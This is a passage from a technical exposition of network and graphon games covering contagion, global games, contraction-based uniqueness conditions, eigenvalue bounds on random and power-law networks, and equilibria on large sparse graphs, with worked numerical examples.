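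Morris proves that the two actions can coexist in equilibrium for every q between the threshold and 1 minus the threshold if the number of players within k links of any player grows more slowly than exponentially in k. On the grid with four neighbours, this range runs from 1/4 to 3/4. In one such equilibrium, everybody on one side of a straight line chooses 1 and everybody on the other side chooses 0.

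Even when contagion is possible, everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium at every q. Contagion makes the equilibrium unique if some players choose 1 whatever the others do. On the line with q below 1/2, one such player is enough. That player's two neighbours each see half of their neighbours choosing 1 and choose it too, then the next two do, and so on, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 1.

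### Private information

Uncertainty about payoffs can produce players of this kind. In *Global Games* (2000), Morris and Shin describe an example by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme in which two players decide whether to invest. A player who doesn't invest gets 0. A player who invests gets r if the other also invests and r − 1 otherwise. If both know r, each does best to invest when r is above 1 and not to invest when r is below 0, whatever the other does. When r is between 0 and 1, it is an equilibrium for both to invest and also for neither to invest.

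Now suppose that each player sees only a private estimate x of r, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ, and has no other information about r. The expected payoff from investing is x minus the probability that the other player does not invest. Players with estimates below 0 therefore do not invest, whatever they believe about the other. A player whose estimate is slightly above 0 does not invest either, because the other's estimate is below 0 with a probability of almost one half. With σ = 0.1, repeating this reasoning rules out investing first for estimates below 0.15, then below 0.25, then below 0.31, and eventually for all estimates below 1/2. Similar reasoning, starting from estimates above 1, where investing is always better, rules out not investing for all estimates above 1/2. The equilibrium is therefore unique, with a cutoff of 1/2, however small σ is.

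This uniqueness has costs in assumptions. There must be values of r at which each action is best regardless of what others do, and players must consider those values possible. Shared information about r must also be imprecise. Suppose both players know that r comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. Morris and Shin show that the equilibrium is then unique, whatever the mean of that distribution, only if

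(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

For τ = 0.1, σ must be below about 0.035 to guarantee a unique equilibrium, so private estimates have to be almost three times as precise as the shared information. If they are less precise and the mean is 1/2, there are three equilibrium cutoffs. In some games with more players or more actions, the form of the errors determines which equilibrium remains as σ shrinks. The modeller then selects an equilibrium by making an assumption about the errors, which are hard to observe, instead of choosing one directly.

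In *Social Connectedness and Local Contagion*, Leister, Zenou and Zhou (2022) study adoption on a network when the value of adopting is uncertain. Their algorithm divides the network into communities whose members are equally inclined to adopt. That inclination depends partly on how many links members have within their own community.

### Differences between players

Morris and Shin show that known differences between players can produce a unique equilibrium, just as private information can. In their model, a continuum of players is spread along a line, and a player at position x earns x + l − 1 from investing, where l is the share of neighbours who invest, with nearer neighbours counting for more. Everyone knows everyone's payoff, but the mathematics is the same as in the case of private estimates. Players below 1/2 do not invest, and players above 1/2 do. If players interacted only with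 others at their own position, every position between 0 and 1 would have two equilibria. Even slight differences are enough for uniqueness, provided that each player interacts with others whose payoffs are close to their own and that the chain of interactions reaches players for whom one action is always best.

If differences are not arranged in this way along the network, they must be large. Suppose everyone interacts equally with everyone and player i earns r_i + l − 1 from investing, where l is the share of the population that invests. Let r_i vary across players normally with mean 1/2 and standard deviation τ. Player i invests if r_i is above 1 − l, so in equilibrium

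l = Φ((l − 1/2)/τ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Half the population investing is always an equilibrium. The right-hand side has its greatest slope there, 0.4/τ, so no other equilibrium exists if τ is at least about 0.4. At τ = 0.2 there are two more, with 0.7 and 99.3 per cent investing.

Requiring this slope not to exceed 1 is close to a contraction condition. Each player's response still jumps, but different players jump at different values of l, so the total responds smoothly. At τ = 0.4, however, about a fifth of the population has r_i below 0 or above 1 and would make the same choice whatever the others did.

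## The contraction condition for a continuum of players

With a continuum of players, integrals replace the sums in the contraction proof. The condition has the same form, but it uses the largest eigenvalue of the graphon operator instead of the interaction matrix's. Proving that an equilibrium exists takes more work than in a finite game, and Parise and Ozdaglar use different assumptions for existence and for uniqueness in the 2023 journal version of their graphon paper.

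### Existence and uniqueness

Player x has the payoff U(s, z, θ(x)), where θ(x) is a personal parameter such as the standalone return, and chooses from a set S(x). Parise and Ozdaglar use three assumptions:

- **Smooth, strongly concave payoffs.** The constants α_U and ℓ_U exist, as in the finite case, and the marginal payoff also changes at a limited rate with θ. Each S(x) is convex and closed. For at least one value of the aggregate, all players' best responses stay within a common bound.
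- **Bounded actions.** A single bounded set contains every player's S(x).
- **Contraction.** (ℓ_U/α_U) λ_max(W) < 1, where λ_max(W) is the largest eigenvalue of the graphon operator.

Smooth payoffs and bounded actions guarantee at least one equilibrium. Smooth payoffs and contraction guarantee exactly one, even if actions have no upper limit.

The existence proof for finite games does not carry over directly to a continuum of players. Brouwer's theorem needs a compact set of profiles, meaning that every sequence of profiles has a subsequence that converges. Every closed and bounded set of profiles is compact in a finite game, but not necessarily in a continuum. For example, dividing the players into 2, 4, 8, … equal intervals, with alternate intervals choosing 1 and 0, gives a sequence of profiles. Any two of these profiles differ for half the players, so they stay a fixed distance apart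 and no subsequence converges.

The graphon operator removes this difficulty because it averages. As the intervals shrink, each player's neighbours come to include as many who choose 1 as who choose 0, and the local aggregates converge to half of what they would be if everyone chose 1. In general, the operator turns any bounded set of profiles into aggregates that lie in a compact set. Best responses change continuously with the aggregates, so they also lie in a compact set, and Schauder's fixed-point theorem then gives an equilibrium. (Strong concavity is convenient here but unnecessary, as Otsuka showed.)

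The uniqueness proof is the same as for finitely many players, except that distance is now the square root of the average squared difference between players' actions. The graphon operator multiplies distances by at most λ_max(W), because a graphon is symmetric and has no negative values. The contraction factor is therefore ρ = (ℓ_U/α_U) λ_max(W).

Two profiles at distance zero can still differ for a set of players too small to affect any integral. If every player without exception best-responds, the two profiles are identical, because they produce the same aggregate for each player and each player has only one best response to it.

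Since W never exceeds 1, neither does λ_max(W). A game with ℓ_U < α_U therefore has a unique equilibrium on every graphon, and a researcher can establish this without knowing the network. *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* uses the same eigenvalue condition for players who choose a path of actions over time.

### The condition on three graphons

With linear-quadratic payoffs, the condition is |α| < 1/λ_max(W).

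| Graphon | Largest eigenvalue | Limit on the size of α |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, W = p | p | 1/p |
| Two communities of 75 and 25 per cent, link rate 0.8 within and 0.1 across | 0.605 | 1.65 |
| Location, W = min(x, y)(1 − max(x, y)) | 1/π², about 0.101 | π², about 9.87 |

On the constant graphon with value p, if everyone chooses 1, every aggregate is p, so p is an eigenvalue. It is the only nonzero eigenvalue, because any profile that averages zero produces aggregates of zero.

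For graphons made of blocks, Parise and Ozdaglar (2023), in *Supplement to "Graphon Games"*, reduce the problem to a matrix with one row and one column per community. Each entry is the link rate between two communities times the size of the influencing community. Here the rows are (0.6, 0.025) and (0.075, 0.2), and the eigenvalues are 0.605 and 0.195. At α = 0.8, the value in the school example, the contraction factor is 0.48 and efforts are 1.97 and 1.33. At α = 1.6, just below the limit, efforts are 32.1 and 7.1.

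The location graphon describes people spread along a street, such as homeowners who take more care of their houses when those nearby do. Differentiating the aggregate Ws twice gives −s, and the aggregate is zero at both ends of the street. An eigenfunction ψ with eigenvalue λ must therefore satisfy ψ = −λψ″ and vanish at 0 and 1. The solutions are sin(kπx) for k = 1, 2, 3, …, with eigenvalues 1/(kπ)². For complements with θ = 1, the same two facts give the equilibrium

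s(x) = cos(√α(x − ½)) / cos(√α/2).

At α = 3, which Parise and Ozdaglar use in their simulations, effort rises from 1 at the ends of the street to 1.54 in the middle. At α = 9, effort in the middle reaches 14.1, and it grows without limit as α approaches π².

A player's degree in a graphon is the share of the population they are linked to. The largest eigenvalue always lies between the average degree and the highest degree, so these two figures give a quick estimate of it. In the two-community example they are 0.54 and 0.625. For a given average degree, the condition is stricter when degrees are unequal. If half of all possible links exist and every player has the same degree, the limit on |α| is 2. If those links instead connect 71 per cent of the population to one another and leave everyone else with none, the largest eigenvalue is 0.71 and the limit is 1.41.

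### Equilibria on sampled networks

Parise and Ozdaglar's convergence theorem connects the graphon equilibrium to finite games. N players are drawn from the graphon, ordered by their position in [0, 1], and linked as the graphon prescribes. Assigning player i's action to every point between (i − 1)/N and i/N turns the finite profile into a step function, and the same construction turns the network into a graphon. The finite game can then be compared with the original graphon game, because the finite profile is an equilibrium exactly when its step function is an equilibrium of the game on the network's graphon.

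The theorem needs all three assumptions above, the same action set for everyone, and some regularity. The interval [0, 1] must split into finitely many pieces within which W and θ change at a limited rate, and θ must be bounded. As N grows, the distance between any equilibrium of the sampled game and the graphon equilibrium then goes to zero with probability 1. With probability at least 1 − 2δ/N, the distance is at most a constant times

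(log(N²/δ)/N)^(1/4),

where δ sets the failure probability and has nothing to do with interaction strength. The rate is slow. With δ = 0.1, this expression is 0.36 for a thousand players and 0.07 for a million.

The fourth root comes from the jumps between pieces. In a sample of 1,000 from the two-community graphon, the number of players in the large community typically differs from 750 by about 14. These 14 players occupy positions that belong to the other community in the graphon, where equilibrium effort differs by 0.64 at α = 0.8. This alone gives a distance of 0.64 × √0.014, or about 0.08. With 100,000 players it is still 0.02. Much of the measured error comes from this mismatch in positions and disappears if one compares each player with the graphon action for their own community. When the graphon has no jumps, the supplement's bounds shrink as 1/√N, up to a logarithmic factor.

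The contraction condition on the graphon is what turns closeness of networks into closeness of equilibria. Let s be the graphon equilibrium, s′ any equilibrium of the sampled game, W′ the step graphon of the sampled network and D the distance between s and s′. Both profiles consist of best responses, so D is at most ℓ_U/α_U times the distance between the aggregates Ws and W′s′. The difference between these aggregates is W(s − s′) + (W − W′)s′. The first term contributes at most ρD, and the second depends only on how far the sampled network is from the graphon. If no action exceeds s_max, then

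D ≤ ρD + (ℓ_U/α_U) ‖W − W′‖ s_max,

and solving for D gives

D ≤ (ℓ_U/α_U) ‖W − W′‖ s_max / (1 − ρ).

Differences in θ add a similar term. The argument still applies if the sampled game has several equilibria, and all of them lie within this distance of the graphon game's equilibrium.

The division by 1 − ρ makes predictions sensitive to small errors near the threshold. For example, with the constant graphon W = 0.5, complements and θ = 1, a sampled network of 100 players could have a link density of 0.51, which is a normal deviation. If we ignore differences in degree, everyone chooses 1/(1 − α × density).

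- At α = 1, ρ is 0.5 and the deviation raises effort from 2 to 2.04.
- At α = 1.9, ρ is 0.95 and the same deviation raises effort from 20 to 32.3.

If the density were 0.53 at α = 1.9, the sampled game would have no equilibrium without a cap on effort. Parise and Ozdaglar can still drop the assumption that actions are bounded in linear-quadratic games with complements, because the network's eigenvalue is very likely to stay below 1/α in a large enough sample.

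The supplement also considers the reverse case, where players on a sampled network take the actions that the graphon equilibrium assigns to their positions. Suppose that the graphon has no jumps and that a change in the aggregate changes payoffs by at most L times as much. Then, with probability at least 1 − 3/N, every player's aggregate on the sampled network is within e of its graphon value, with e of order √(log N/N). This shifts the payoff from any action by at most Le, so no player can gain more than 2Le by deviating, and the actions form an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 2Le.

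All these results assume that players know the whole sampled network. If they know only the graphon and their own position, the graphon game is an exact model when payoffs are linear-quadratic, because a player at x then cares only about the expected aggregate, ∫ W(x, y)s(y) dy. Parise and Ozdaglar conclude that the graphon equilibria are exactly the symmetric Bayesian equilibria of the sampled game, in which players at the same position use the same action. The contraction condition then guarantees a single symmetric equilibrium for any number of players. For other payoffs, the graphon equilibrium is only approximately a Bayesian equilibrium, and the error shrinks as the smallest possible population grows.

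Everything above concerns dense networks, where a player's number of neighbours grows in proportion to the population. Parise and Ozdaglar extend the theorem to sparser networks and to players who respond to their neighbours' average. *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs* covers networks where the number of neighbours stays finite as the population grows.

### Players who respond to states

In *Stochastic Graphon Games* (Carmona, Cooney and colleagues, 2019), players respond to their neighbours' states, which depend on actions and on chance. In one example, people at a beach tell an attendant where to put their towels, and the attendant misses by a random amount. Everyone wants a spot near the entrance at 0, near the concession stand at 1 and near their friends' towels. With equal weights on the three, the best response is (1 + z)/3, so the contraction factor is λ_max(W)/3 and every graphon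 gives a unique equilibrium.

A player's state may also depend directly on the neighbours' states. Suppose that it changes by at most a per unit of the player's own action and by at most c per unit of the aggregate. Carmona and colleagues prove uniqueness if c‖W‖ < 1 and

(ℓ_U/α_U) × a‖W‖ / (1 − c‖W‖) < 1.

They use the norm ‖W‖ because their graphons may take negative values. With a = 1 and c = 0, as in the beach example, the condition is the same as Parise and Ozdaglar's. With a = c = 1 and ‖W‖ = 0.5, the network's factor is 1 instead of 0.5, because neighbours also pass on the influence of their own neighbours.

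Their convergence theorem requires no regularity of the graphon, but they assume that each finite game has a unique equilibrium, and they measure distance after rearranging the players to make it as small as possible. The error bound for sampled networks contains the term √184/(log₂ N)^(1/4), multiplied by a constant that depends on the payoffs. For a billion players the term is 5.8, and it falls below 1 only when N exceeds 2^33,856, so the bound is useless for any real population. The regularity that Parise and Ozdaglar assume in 2023 is therefore very useful.

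### Substitutes beyond the threshold

With strategic substitutes, many graphon games have one equilibrium at any interaction strength. Suppose that a player's best response never rises when the aggregate rises, and let s and t be two equilibria with difference d = s − t. A player who does more in s than in t must face a lower aggregate in s. So for every player whose action differs, d(x) times the change in aggregate, (Wd)(x), is negative. If a positive share of players differ, the integral of d(x)(Wd)(x) over all players is negative too. But this integral equals

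λ_1 d_1² + λ_2 d_2² + …,

where the λ_k are the operator's eigenvalues and d_k measures how much of d follows the k-th eigenfunction. If no eigenvalue is negative, the integral cannot be negative, so s and t must coincide.

The argument does not depend on the size of α_U or ℓ_U, and players may have different and nonlinear responses. Existence still requires bounded actions. In linear-quadratic games with strategic substitutes, actions are automatically bounded because no player chooses more than their own θ.

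All three graphons in the table have no negative eigenvalue. The contraction condition limits |α| to 1.65 on the two-community graphon, yet at α = −10 and θ = 1 the only equilibrium is an effort of 0.13 in the large community and 0.30 in the small one. On the location graphon at α = −100, ten times the limit, the only equilibrium is

s(x) = cosh(10(x − ½)) / cosh(5),

which falls from 1 at the ends of the street to 0.013 in the middle.

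More generally, take any number of communities of any sizes, with one link rate within communities and another across them. The integral of d(x)(Wd)(x) is then the across rate times the square of the total change, plus the within rate minus the across rate, times the sum of the squared total changes in each community. This cannot be negative if players link at least as often within their community as across. In a finite network, the corresponding sum is negative for some changes, because the lowest eigenvalue is always negative. For the complete network with N players, that eigenvalue divided by N is −1/N, which goes to zero in the continuum.

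Links that run mostly between groups bring back several equilibria. Divide the population into two equal halves, with W = 1 between the halves and 0 within them. The eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5. At α = −3 and θ = 1, members of each half share an aggregate and so choose the same effort:

a = max(0, 1 − 1.5b), b = max(0, 1 − 1.5a).

This is the two-player game with δ = 1.5, and its three equilibria are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The contraction condition is exact here because the equilibrium is unique if and only if |α| is below 2.

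Between these extremes, the lowest eigenvalue determines where uniqueness ends, as in finite networks. If the link rate is 0.1 within each half and 0.8 between them, the reverse of the school example, the eigenvalues are 0.45 and −0.35. The contraction condition guarantees uniqueness for |α| below 2.22, but with linear best responses the equilibrium remains unique up to 1/0.35, or 2.86. From that point on, there is also an equilibrium in which one half does nothing while the other contributes.

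The common simplification of studying one representative player can miss equilibria. Carmona and colleagues prove that if all players have the same degree, any equilibrium of the corresponding mean field game, in which everyone responds to the population average, is also an equilibrium of the graphon game. The converse holds on constant graphons, but it fails in the example where each half of the population is linked only to the other half. In that example, every player has degree 0.5 and the mean field game has only the equilibrium 0.4, so studying it alone would miss the two equilibria in which half the population free-rides.

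The error bound for sampled networks improves as well when efforts are substitutes. With linear best responses and no negative eigenvalue, combining the two equilibrium inequalities gives

D ≤ |α| ‖W − W′‖ s_max,

without the division by 1 − ρ. Equilibria on sampled networks then approach the graphon equilibrium at any interaction strength. On the constant graphon W = 0.5 at α = −1.9, a link density of 0.51 changes effort only from 0.513 to 0.508.

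Carmona and colleagues also give a uniqueness theorem based on monotonicity, for general costs J(s, z). For two profiles s and t with aggregates z and z′, they consider for each player

J(s, z) − J(s, z′) − J(t, z) + J(t, z′),

and require this to be at least zero for a positive share of players, whatever the two profiles are. If s and t are different equilibria, they argue, the expression is negative for almost every player, which is a contradiction. But it is zero for players who act the same way in both equilibria, so the theorem fails as they state it. Let half the population have no links, and let two groups of a quarter each be linked only to each other, with α = −6. The unlinked players always face an aggregate of zero, so they meet the requirement for any two profiles. The linked groups still have the three equilibria above.

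The proof works if the average of the expression over all players is required to be at least zero. Carmona and colleagues' example satisfies this stricter condition. On the constant graphon W = 1, with the best response −2z and no lower bound on actions, the contraction factor is 2, but the average is twice the squared difference between the two profiles' mean actions, which is never negative. The only equilibrium is that everyone chooses zero.

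With complements, crossing the threshold has the same consequences as in a finite network. On the constant graphon W = p, all players face the same aggregate, so if they also have the same return and the same cap, their equilibrium efforts are the same as those of two linked players who respond to each other with strength αp.

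## What the condition requires as a finite network grows

Finite network games usually don't divide each player's aggregate by the size of the population, as graphon games do. A pupil with 20 friends responds to the sum of their efforts, whether the school has 200 pupils or 2,000. The contraction condition then requires δ times the network's largest eigenvalue to be below 1, and this eigenvalue usually grows as players join. A value of δ small enough to guarantee a unique equilibrium in a small network may therefore be too large to guarantee one in a larger network of the same kind.

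### Dense random networks

In a random network, each pair of N players is linked with probability p. If everyone raises their effort by one unit, each player's local aggregate rises by their number of neighbours, about Np, which is also roughly the largest eigenvalue. *The Eigenvalues of Random Symmetric Matrices* (Füredi and Komlós, 1981) showed that for fixed p the mean of this eigenvalue is about (N − 1)p + 1 − p and its variance does not grow with N. For N = 1,000 and p = 0.1, the mean is 100.8 and the standard deviation about 0.4. The limit on δ is therefore close to 0.01 in practically every such network, and a researcher can calculate it from N and p alone.

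For substitutes, the limit depends on the lowest eigenvalue, which is much smaller in size. If a random half of the players add a unit of effort and the other half drop one, the changes largely cancel among any player's neighbours. They leave a random net change with a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)), or 9.5 in this example. A pattern of changes chosen to exploit the network's accidental gaps can at most roughly double this. Füredi and Komlós proved that if a random matrix has entries with mean zero and standard deviation σ, all its eigenvalues are at most about 2σ√N in size. Subtracting p from every off-diagonal entry of the interaction matrix gives such a matrix, and adding p back lowers no eigenvalue by more than p. The lowest eigenvalue is therefore about −2√(Np(1 − p)), or −19.

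| Players (p = 0.1) | Largest eigenvalue | Lowest eigenvalue | Limit on δ, any game | Limit on δ, substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | −19 | 0.01 | 0.053 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | −60 | 0.001 | 0.017 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | −190 | 0.0001 | 0.0053 |

Both limits on δ fall to zero as the network grows, so any fixed δ eventually violates both conditions. Suppose δ = 0.005 and the standalone return is 1. With complements, everyone chooses an effort of about 2 when there are 1,000 players and about 10 when there are 1,800. Beyond 2,000 players, there is no equilibrium unless effort is capped. With substitutes, the equilibrium stays unique up to about 111,000 players.

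Dividing the aggregate by N amounts to setting δ = α/N. The condition for any game then becomes α < 1/p, so the limit on α is 10 at every N. For substitutes, the limit on α rises with N, from 53 at 1,000 players to 527 at 100,000, which is consistent with the result that the constant graphon has a unique equilibrium at any strength of substitution. This scaling assumes that each neighbour matters half as much when the population doubles. That is plausible if people have more neighbours in a larger population and divide a fixed amount of attention among them, but it is a poor model of a pupil who has the same ten friends in a small school or a large one.

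### Hubs

Most large social networks are sparse, and a few people have far more links than the rest, so the average number of links is a poor guide to the largest eigenvalue. As in a graphon, the largest eigenvalue lies between the average number of links and the largest number that any player has, Δ. It is also at least √Δ, because the best-connected player and their neighbours form a star with largest eigenvalue √Δ, and adding links cannot lower the eigenvalue.

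A hub with 10,000 links brings the limit on δ down to 0.01 for the whole network, even if a million other players have ten links each. If the hub does one unit more, each neighbour adds δ. Together they add 10,000δ, and the hub responds by adding 10,000δ². When δ exceeds 0.01, this response is larger than the original unit, so the hub and its neighbours keep raising each other's actions without limit. In a connected network of complements with positive returns and no cap on actions, there is then no equilibrium, even for players many links away from the hub.

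With substitutes, a hub can make the condition fail without producing several equilibria. If no two of its neighbours are linked, the lowest eigenvalue is −√Δ or lower, so the condition still fails once δ reaches 1/√Δ. But a hub whose neighbours have no other links produces several equilibria only for unusual standalone returns. At δ = 0.02 and with 10,000 neighbours, the hub's return must be between 50 and 200 times each neighbour's.

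Krivelevich and Sudakov proved in *The largest eigenvalue of sparse random graphs* that in a random network where every pair of players has the same chance p of a link, the largest eigenvalue is close to the larger of √Δ and Np, where Δ is the most links any player has. If the average number of links stays fixed while N grows, Δ still tends to grow, and the eigenvalue grows like √(ln N/ln ln N). So no fixed δ satisfies the contraction condition at every N, even if the average player has only one link.

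This growth is extremely slow, and its practical importance depends on the average number of links. When players have ten links on average, √Δ exceeds 10 only once somebody has more than 100 links, which takes about 2 × 10^63 players, so the limit on δ is near 0.1 at any realistic size. When they have three on average, √Δ exceeds 3 once somebody has more than nine links, which takes only about a thousand players. *Spectral Edge in Sparse Random Graphs* (2020) describes the same switch as a threshold in link density. The largest number of links any player has determines the eigenvalue below the threshold, and the total number of links in the network determines it above.

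Below the threshold, the lowest eigenvalue no longer gives a better limit for substitutes. Krivelevich and Sudakov show that in networks this sparse, almost surely no player belongs to more than one cycle of three or four links, so at most one pair of the hub's neighbours is linked to each other. If we leave out one of that pair, the hub and its other neighbours form a star with Δ − 1 outer players and no links among them. The lowest eigenvalue is therefore at most −√(Δ − 1), which is almost as large in magnitude as the largest eigenvalue.

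### Unequal numbers of links

Chung, Lu and Vu (2003), in *Eigenvalues of Random Power law Graphs*, studied random networks in which each player i has their own expected number of links w_i, and the chance of a link between two players is proportional to the product of their numbers. Besides the largest expected number m, the eigenvalue depends on

d̃ = (w_1² + … + w_n²)/(w_1 + … + w_n),

which is the average number of links of the person one reaches by following a random link. Chung and colleagues proved that the largest eigenvalue is close to d̃ if d̃ exceeds √m by a factor of log n, and close to √m if √m exceeds d̃ by a factor of log² n.

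Suppose that 1 per cent of a million players expect 1,000 links each and the others expect 10. The average is about 20. But half of all link ends belong to the well-connected 1 per cent, so d̃ is about 507, while √m is about 32. The limit on δ is about 0.002, compared with 0.05 in a random network where everyone expects 20 links. The well-connected players are mostly linked to one another and reinforce each other's efforts directly.

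Many real networks roughly follow a power law, in which the number of players with k links is proportional to 1/k^β. Chung and colleagues cite exponents β of 2.1 to 2.4 for the Internet, 2.3 for Hollywood actors and 2.1 for telephone calls. If the largest number of links, m, is large enough, the largest eigenvalue is about √m when β is above 2.5, and grows like m^(3−β) when β is between 2 and 2.5, as in all three examples. A tenfold increase in m cuts the limit on δ by a factor of about 8 at β = 2.1, compared with about 3 when β is above 2.5.

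When d̃ and √m are close to each other, the eigenvalue can exceed both. In an example from Chung and colleagues, each hub has about m ordinary neighbours and √m links to other hubs. Suppose every hub changes its effort by a and every ordinary neighbour by b, and that adding up the changes of a player's neighbours gives λ times the player's own change. Then λa = √m a + mb for the hubs and λb = a for their neighbours, so λ² = √m λ + m, and λ is 1.618√m. With m = 10,000, the limit on δ is 0.0062. Using the larger of d̃ and √m instead of λ would give 0.01.

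Measured networks can also have a largest eigenvalue well above their average number of links per user. Preciado and colleagues bounded the eigenvalues of a part of Facebook with 2,404 users and 22,786 friendships, or 19 per user, using counts of links, triangles and cycles of four and five links. These counts imply that the largest eigenvalue is at least 45, so with complements, δ must be below about 0.022. In 100 such subnetworks, this kind of lower bound was very close to the true largest eigenvalue. Their bound on the lowest eigenvalue was looser.

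### Dividing by the expected number of links

In a sparse network, the number of neighbours rises more slowly than N, so dividing the aggregate by N would make their influence vanish as N grows. Parise and Ozdaglar therefore link players at positions x and y with probability κ_N W(x, y), where κ_N may shrink towards zero, and divide the sum over neighbours by κ_N N. The limit is the same graphon game as before, with the same uniqueness condition.

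Their simulations use κ_N = 40/N^0.8 and α = 2.65. As the population rises from 300 to 1,200, the average number of links rises from 18.5 to 24.9, and the influence of each neighbour falls from 0.021 to 0.016. The combined influence of an average player's neighbours stays at about 0.4.

This extension requires κ_N N, and hence the number of neighbours, to grow faster than log N. The proof relies on the sums over neighbours being close to their expected values across the whole network. If players have only about log N neighbours, some of the N players will by chance have far more or fewer than expected. Sparsity adds a term of order √(log(N/δ_N)/(κ_N N)) to the error bound, where δ_N sets the probability that the bound fails. With 1,200 players and a failure probability of about 0.02 per cent, this term is 0.32 before multiplying by an unknown constant. Parise and Ozdaglar nevertheless find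 the graphon useful in practice in networks of this size.

The extension also does not cover networks with the kind of hubs that break the contraction condition. Since W is at most 1, no player's expected number of links exceeds κ_N N, so the best-connected players can have at most a fixed multiple of the average number, however large the network becomes.

### Averaging over neighbours

Another remedy is to let players respond to the average of their neighbours' actions. Each row of the interaction matrix then sums to 1 (or to 0 for a player without neighbours), so the row-sum condition becomes ℓ_U/α_U < 1 on every network, however large the network or its hubs. In a star with linear responses of strength δ, for example, if the hub raises its action by one unit, each outer player raises theirs by δ. The hub responds to the average of these increases and so raises its action by a further δ²,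 whether it has 10 neighbours or 10,000.

For complements with linear responses, positive returns and no cap on actions, the limit of 1 on δ is exact. Suppose δ is at least 1, every player has neighbours, and an equilibrium exists. The player with the lowest action faces an average at least as high as that action, so their response is at least δ times the lowest action plus a positive return. This exceeds the lowest action, which is a contradiction, so no equilibrium exists.

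However, averaging changes the model's predictions. In the three-player line with δ = 0.5 and standalone returns of 1, the players choose (3, 4, 3) when they respond to sums and (2, 2, 2) when they respond to averages. When players respond to averages and have equal returns, their position in the network has no effect on effort. The effect of a new friendship can also differ. If a pupil has two friends who each study four hours and makes a third who studies one, the sum rises from 8 to 9 and the average falls from 4 to 3. With complements, the pupil studies more if he responds to the sum and less if he responds to the average. Which model describes a given group is an empirical question. A condition that holds at every N is convenient, but that isn't evidence that people respond to averages.

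Parise and Ozdaglar also extend their graphon results to averages, provided that every player is linked to at least a share d_min of the population. Their uniqueness condition is (ℓ_U/α_U) × λ_max(W)/d_min < 1. In the two-community school, λ_max is 0.605 and d_min is 0.275, so the condition holds only for |α| below about 0.45. The row-sum argument, which also works for a continuum of players, covers a wider range here, guaranteeing a unique equilibrium for every |α| below 1.

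### Networks where each player has a few neighbours

A graphon cannot represent a network in which the number of neighbours stays bounded as N grows, because the effects of a few neighbours do not average out. *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs*, by Eyal Neuman and Sturmius Tuschmann, covers this case. The network can be infinite if each player has finitely many neighbours, and players may choose a path of actions over time. Players respond to the average of their neighbours' actions, so ℓ_U/α_U < 1 is again enough for a unique equilibrium. If no player has more than D neighbours, the theory also works when players respond to the sum of their neighbours' actions divided by D. But if D is 10,000 because of a single hub, a player with ten neighbours hardly responds to them.

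Write ρ for ℓ_U/α_U, and suppose that actions never exceed M in size and that the players' standalone returns, or other personal shocks, are independent. Neuman and Tuschmann prove that the correlation between the actions of distant players falls exponentially with distance. Take two groups with h_1 and h_2 members, a distance of d links apart. For any function of the first group's actions and any function of the second's, both bounded by 1 and changing by at most 1 per unit of distance between profiles, the covariance is at most

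2ρ^k M(h_1 + h_2), where k is d/2, rounded up.

The proof starts every player's action at zero and applies k rounds of best responses. Each player's action then depends only on the shocks of players fewer than k links away. These sets of players do not overlap for the two groups, so the two groups' actions after k rounds are independent. The equilibrium actions differ from the actions after k rounds by at most ρ^k M.

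For two single players 20 links apart, with ρ = 0.5 and M = 1, the bound is 0.004. But in many social networks, any two people are only a few links apart. At five links the bound is 0.5, which is a weak limit because the covariance of these functions can never exceed 1. The actual correlation can be much weaker than the bound. For example, on an infinite line with linear responses and ρ = 0.5, each additional link reduces the effect of one player's shock on another player's action by a factor of almost 4.

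If each player takes the action found by solving the game only among players within k links of them, the resulting actions also form an approximate equilibrium of the whole network. If payoffs change by at most L_a per unit of one's own action and L_z per unit of the aggregate, nobody can gain more than 2ρ^k M(L_a + 2L_z) by deviating. With ρ = 0.5 and the other constants equal to 1, this bound first falls below 0.01 at k = 10. On a square grid, each local game then has 221 players. Where everyone has 20 neighbours, ten links will usually reach the entire network, so the method saves no computation.

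If a researcher knows the equilibrium actions at the edge of a neighbourhood, holding those actions fixed and letting the players inside respond repeatedly leads to exactly the actions they take in the equilibrium of the whole network. A researcher who surveys one district, including its outermost players, can therefore ignore everyone beyond it.

Neuman and Tuschmann also prove a limit theorem for growing networks. A sequence of networks converges locally if, for every k, the joint distribution of the network and the players' shocks within k links of a randomly chosen player converges as the networks grow. For example, rings of N players converge to an infinite line, and random networks with a fixed average number of links converge to a random tree. If ρ is below 1, actions are bounded and all players have the same set of actions, the probability that a randomly chosen player's equilibrium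 action falls in a given range converges to its value in the infinite game, unless the limit puts positive probability exactly on the range's endpoints. Unlike a graphon equilibrium, this limit remains random from player to player, because each player's action depends on a few particular neighbours and their shocks.

This theorem does not cover networks where the typical number of neighbours grows without bound but more slowly than log N. Such growth is too fast for a local limit to exist and too slow for Parise and Ozdaglar's proof. In games based on averages, each finite game of this kind still has a unique equilibrium when ρ is below 1, but neither theorem establishes what the equilibria approach as N grows.

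When ρ is above 1, distant players can matter as much as near ones, and the contagion that Morris found on a line can occur with continuous responses too. Suppose each player on an infinite line chooses min(3, max(0, 2a − 1)), where a is the average of their two neighbours' choices, so that ρ is 2. Everyone choosing 0 is then an equilibrium. But if one player always chooses 3, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 3.

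## Graphon games without strict concavity

Parise and Ozdaglar assume smooth, strongly concave payoffs even to prove that a graphon game has an equilibrium. Many reasonable payoffs do not meet these conditions. One example is −|s − z|, where s is the player's strategy and z is the neighbours' aggregate. It is not smooth, because it has a kink at its peak, and not strongly concave, because it is linear on either side. Otsuka's existence theorem covers this example because the payoff is continuous and quasi-concave.

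### What the theorem assumes

Player t chooses an action from the set S(t), and the payoff U(t, a, e) depends on the action a and the local aggregate e. Players may have entirely different payoff functions. Otsuka's assumptions are:

- **Action sets.** Each S(t) is nonempty, convex and weakly compact. If actions are single numbers, this means a closed interval of finite length. The limits on players' actions may differ, but their average must be finite.
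- **Continuity.** U is continuous in a and e together.
- **Quasi-concavity.** For every aggregate, U is quasi-concave in the player's own action.
- **Measurability.** Action sets and payoffs vary across players regularly enough for the integrals to make sense. (A further technical condition on the set of players always holds when the players are the points of [0, 1].)

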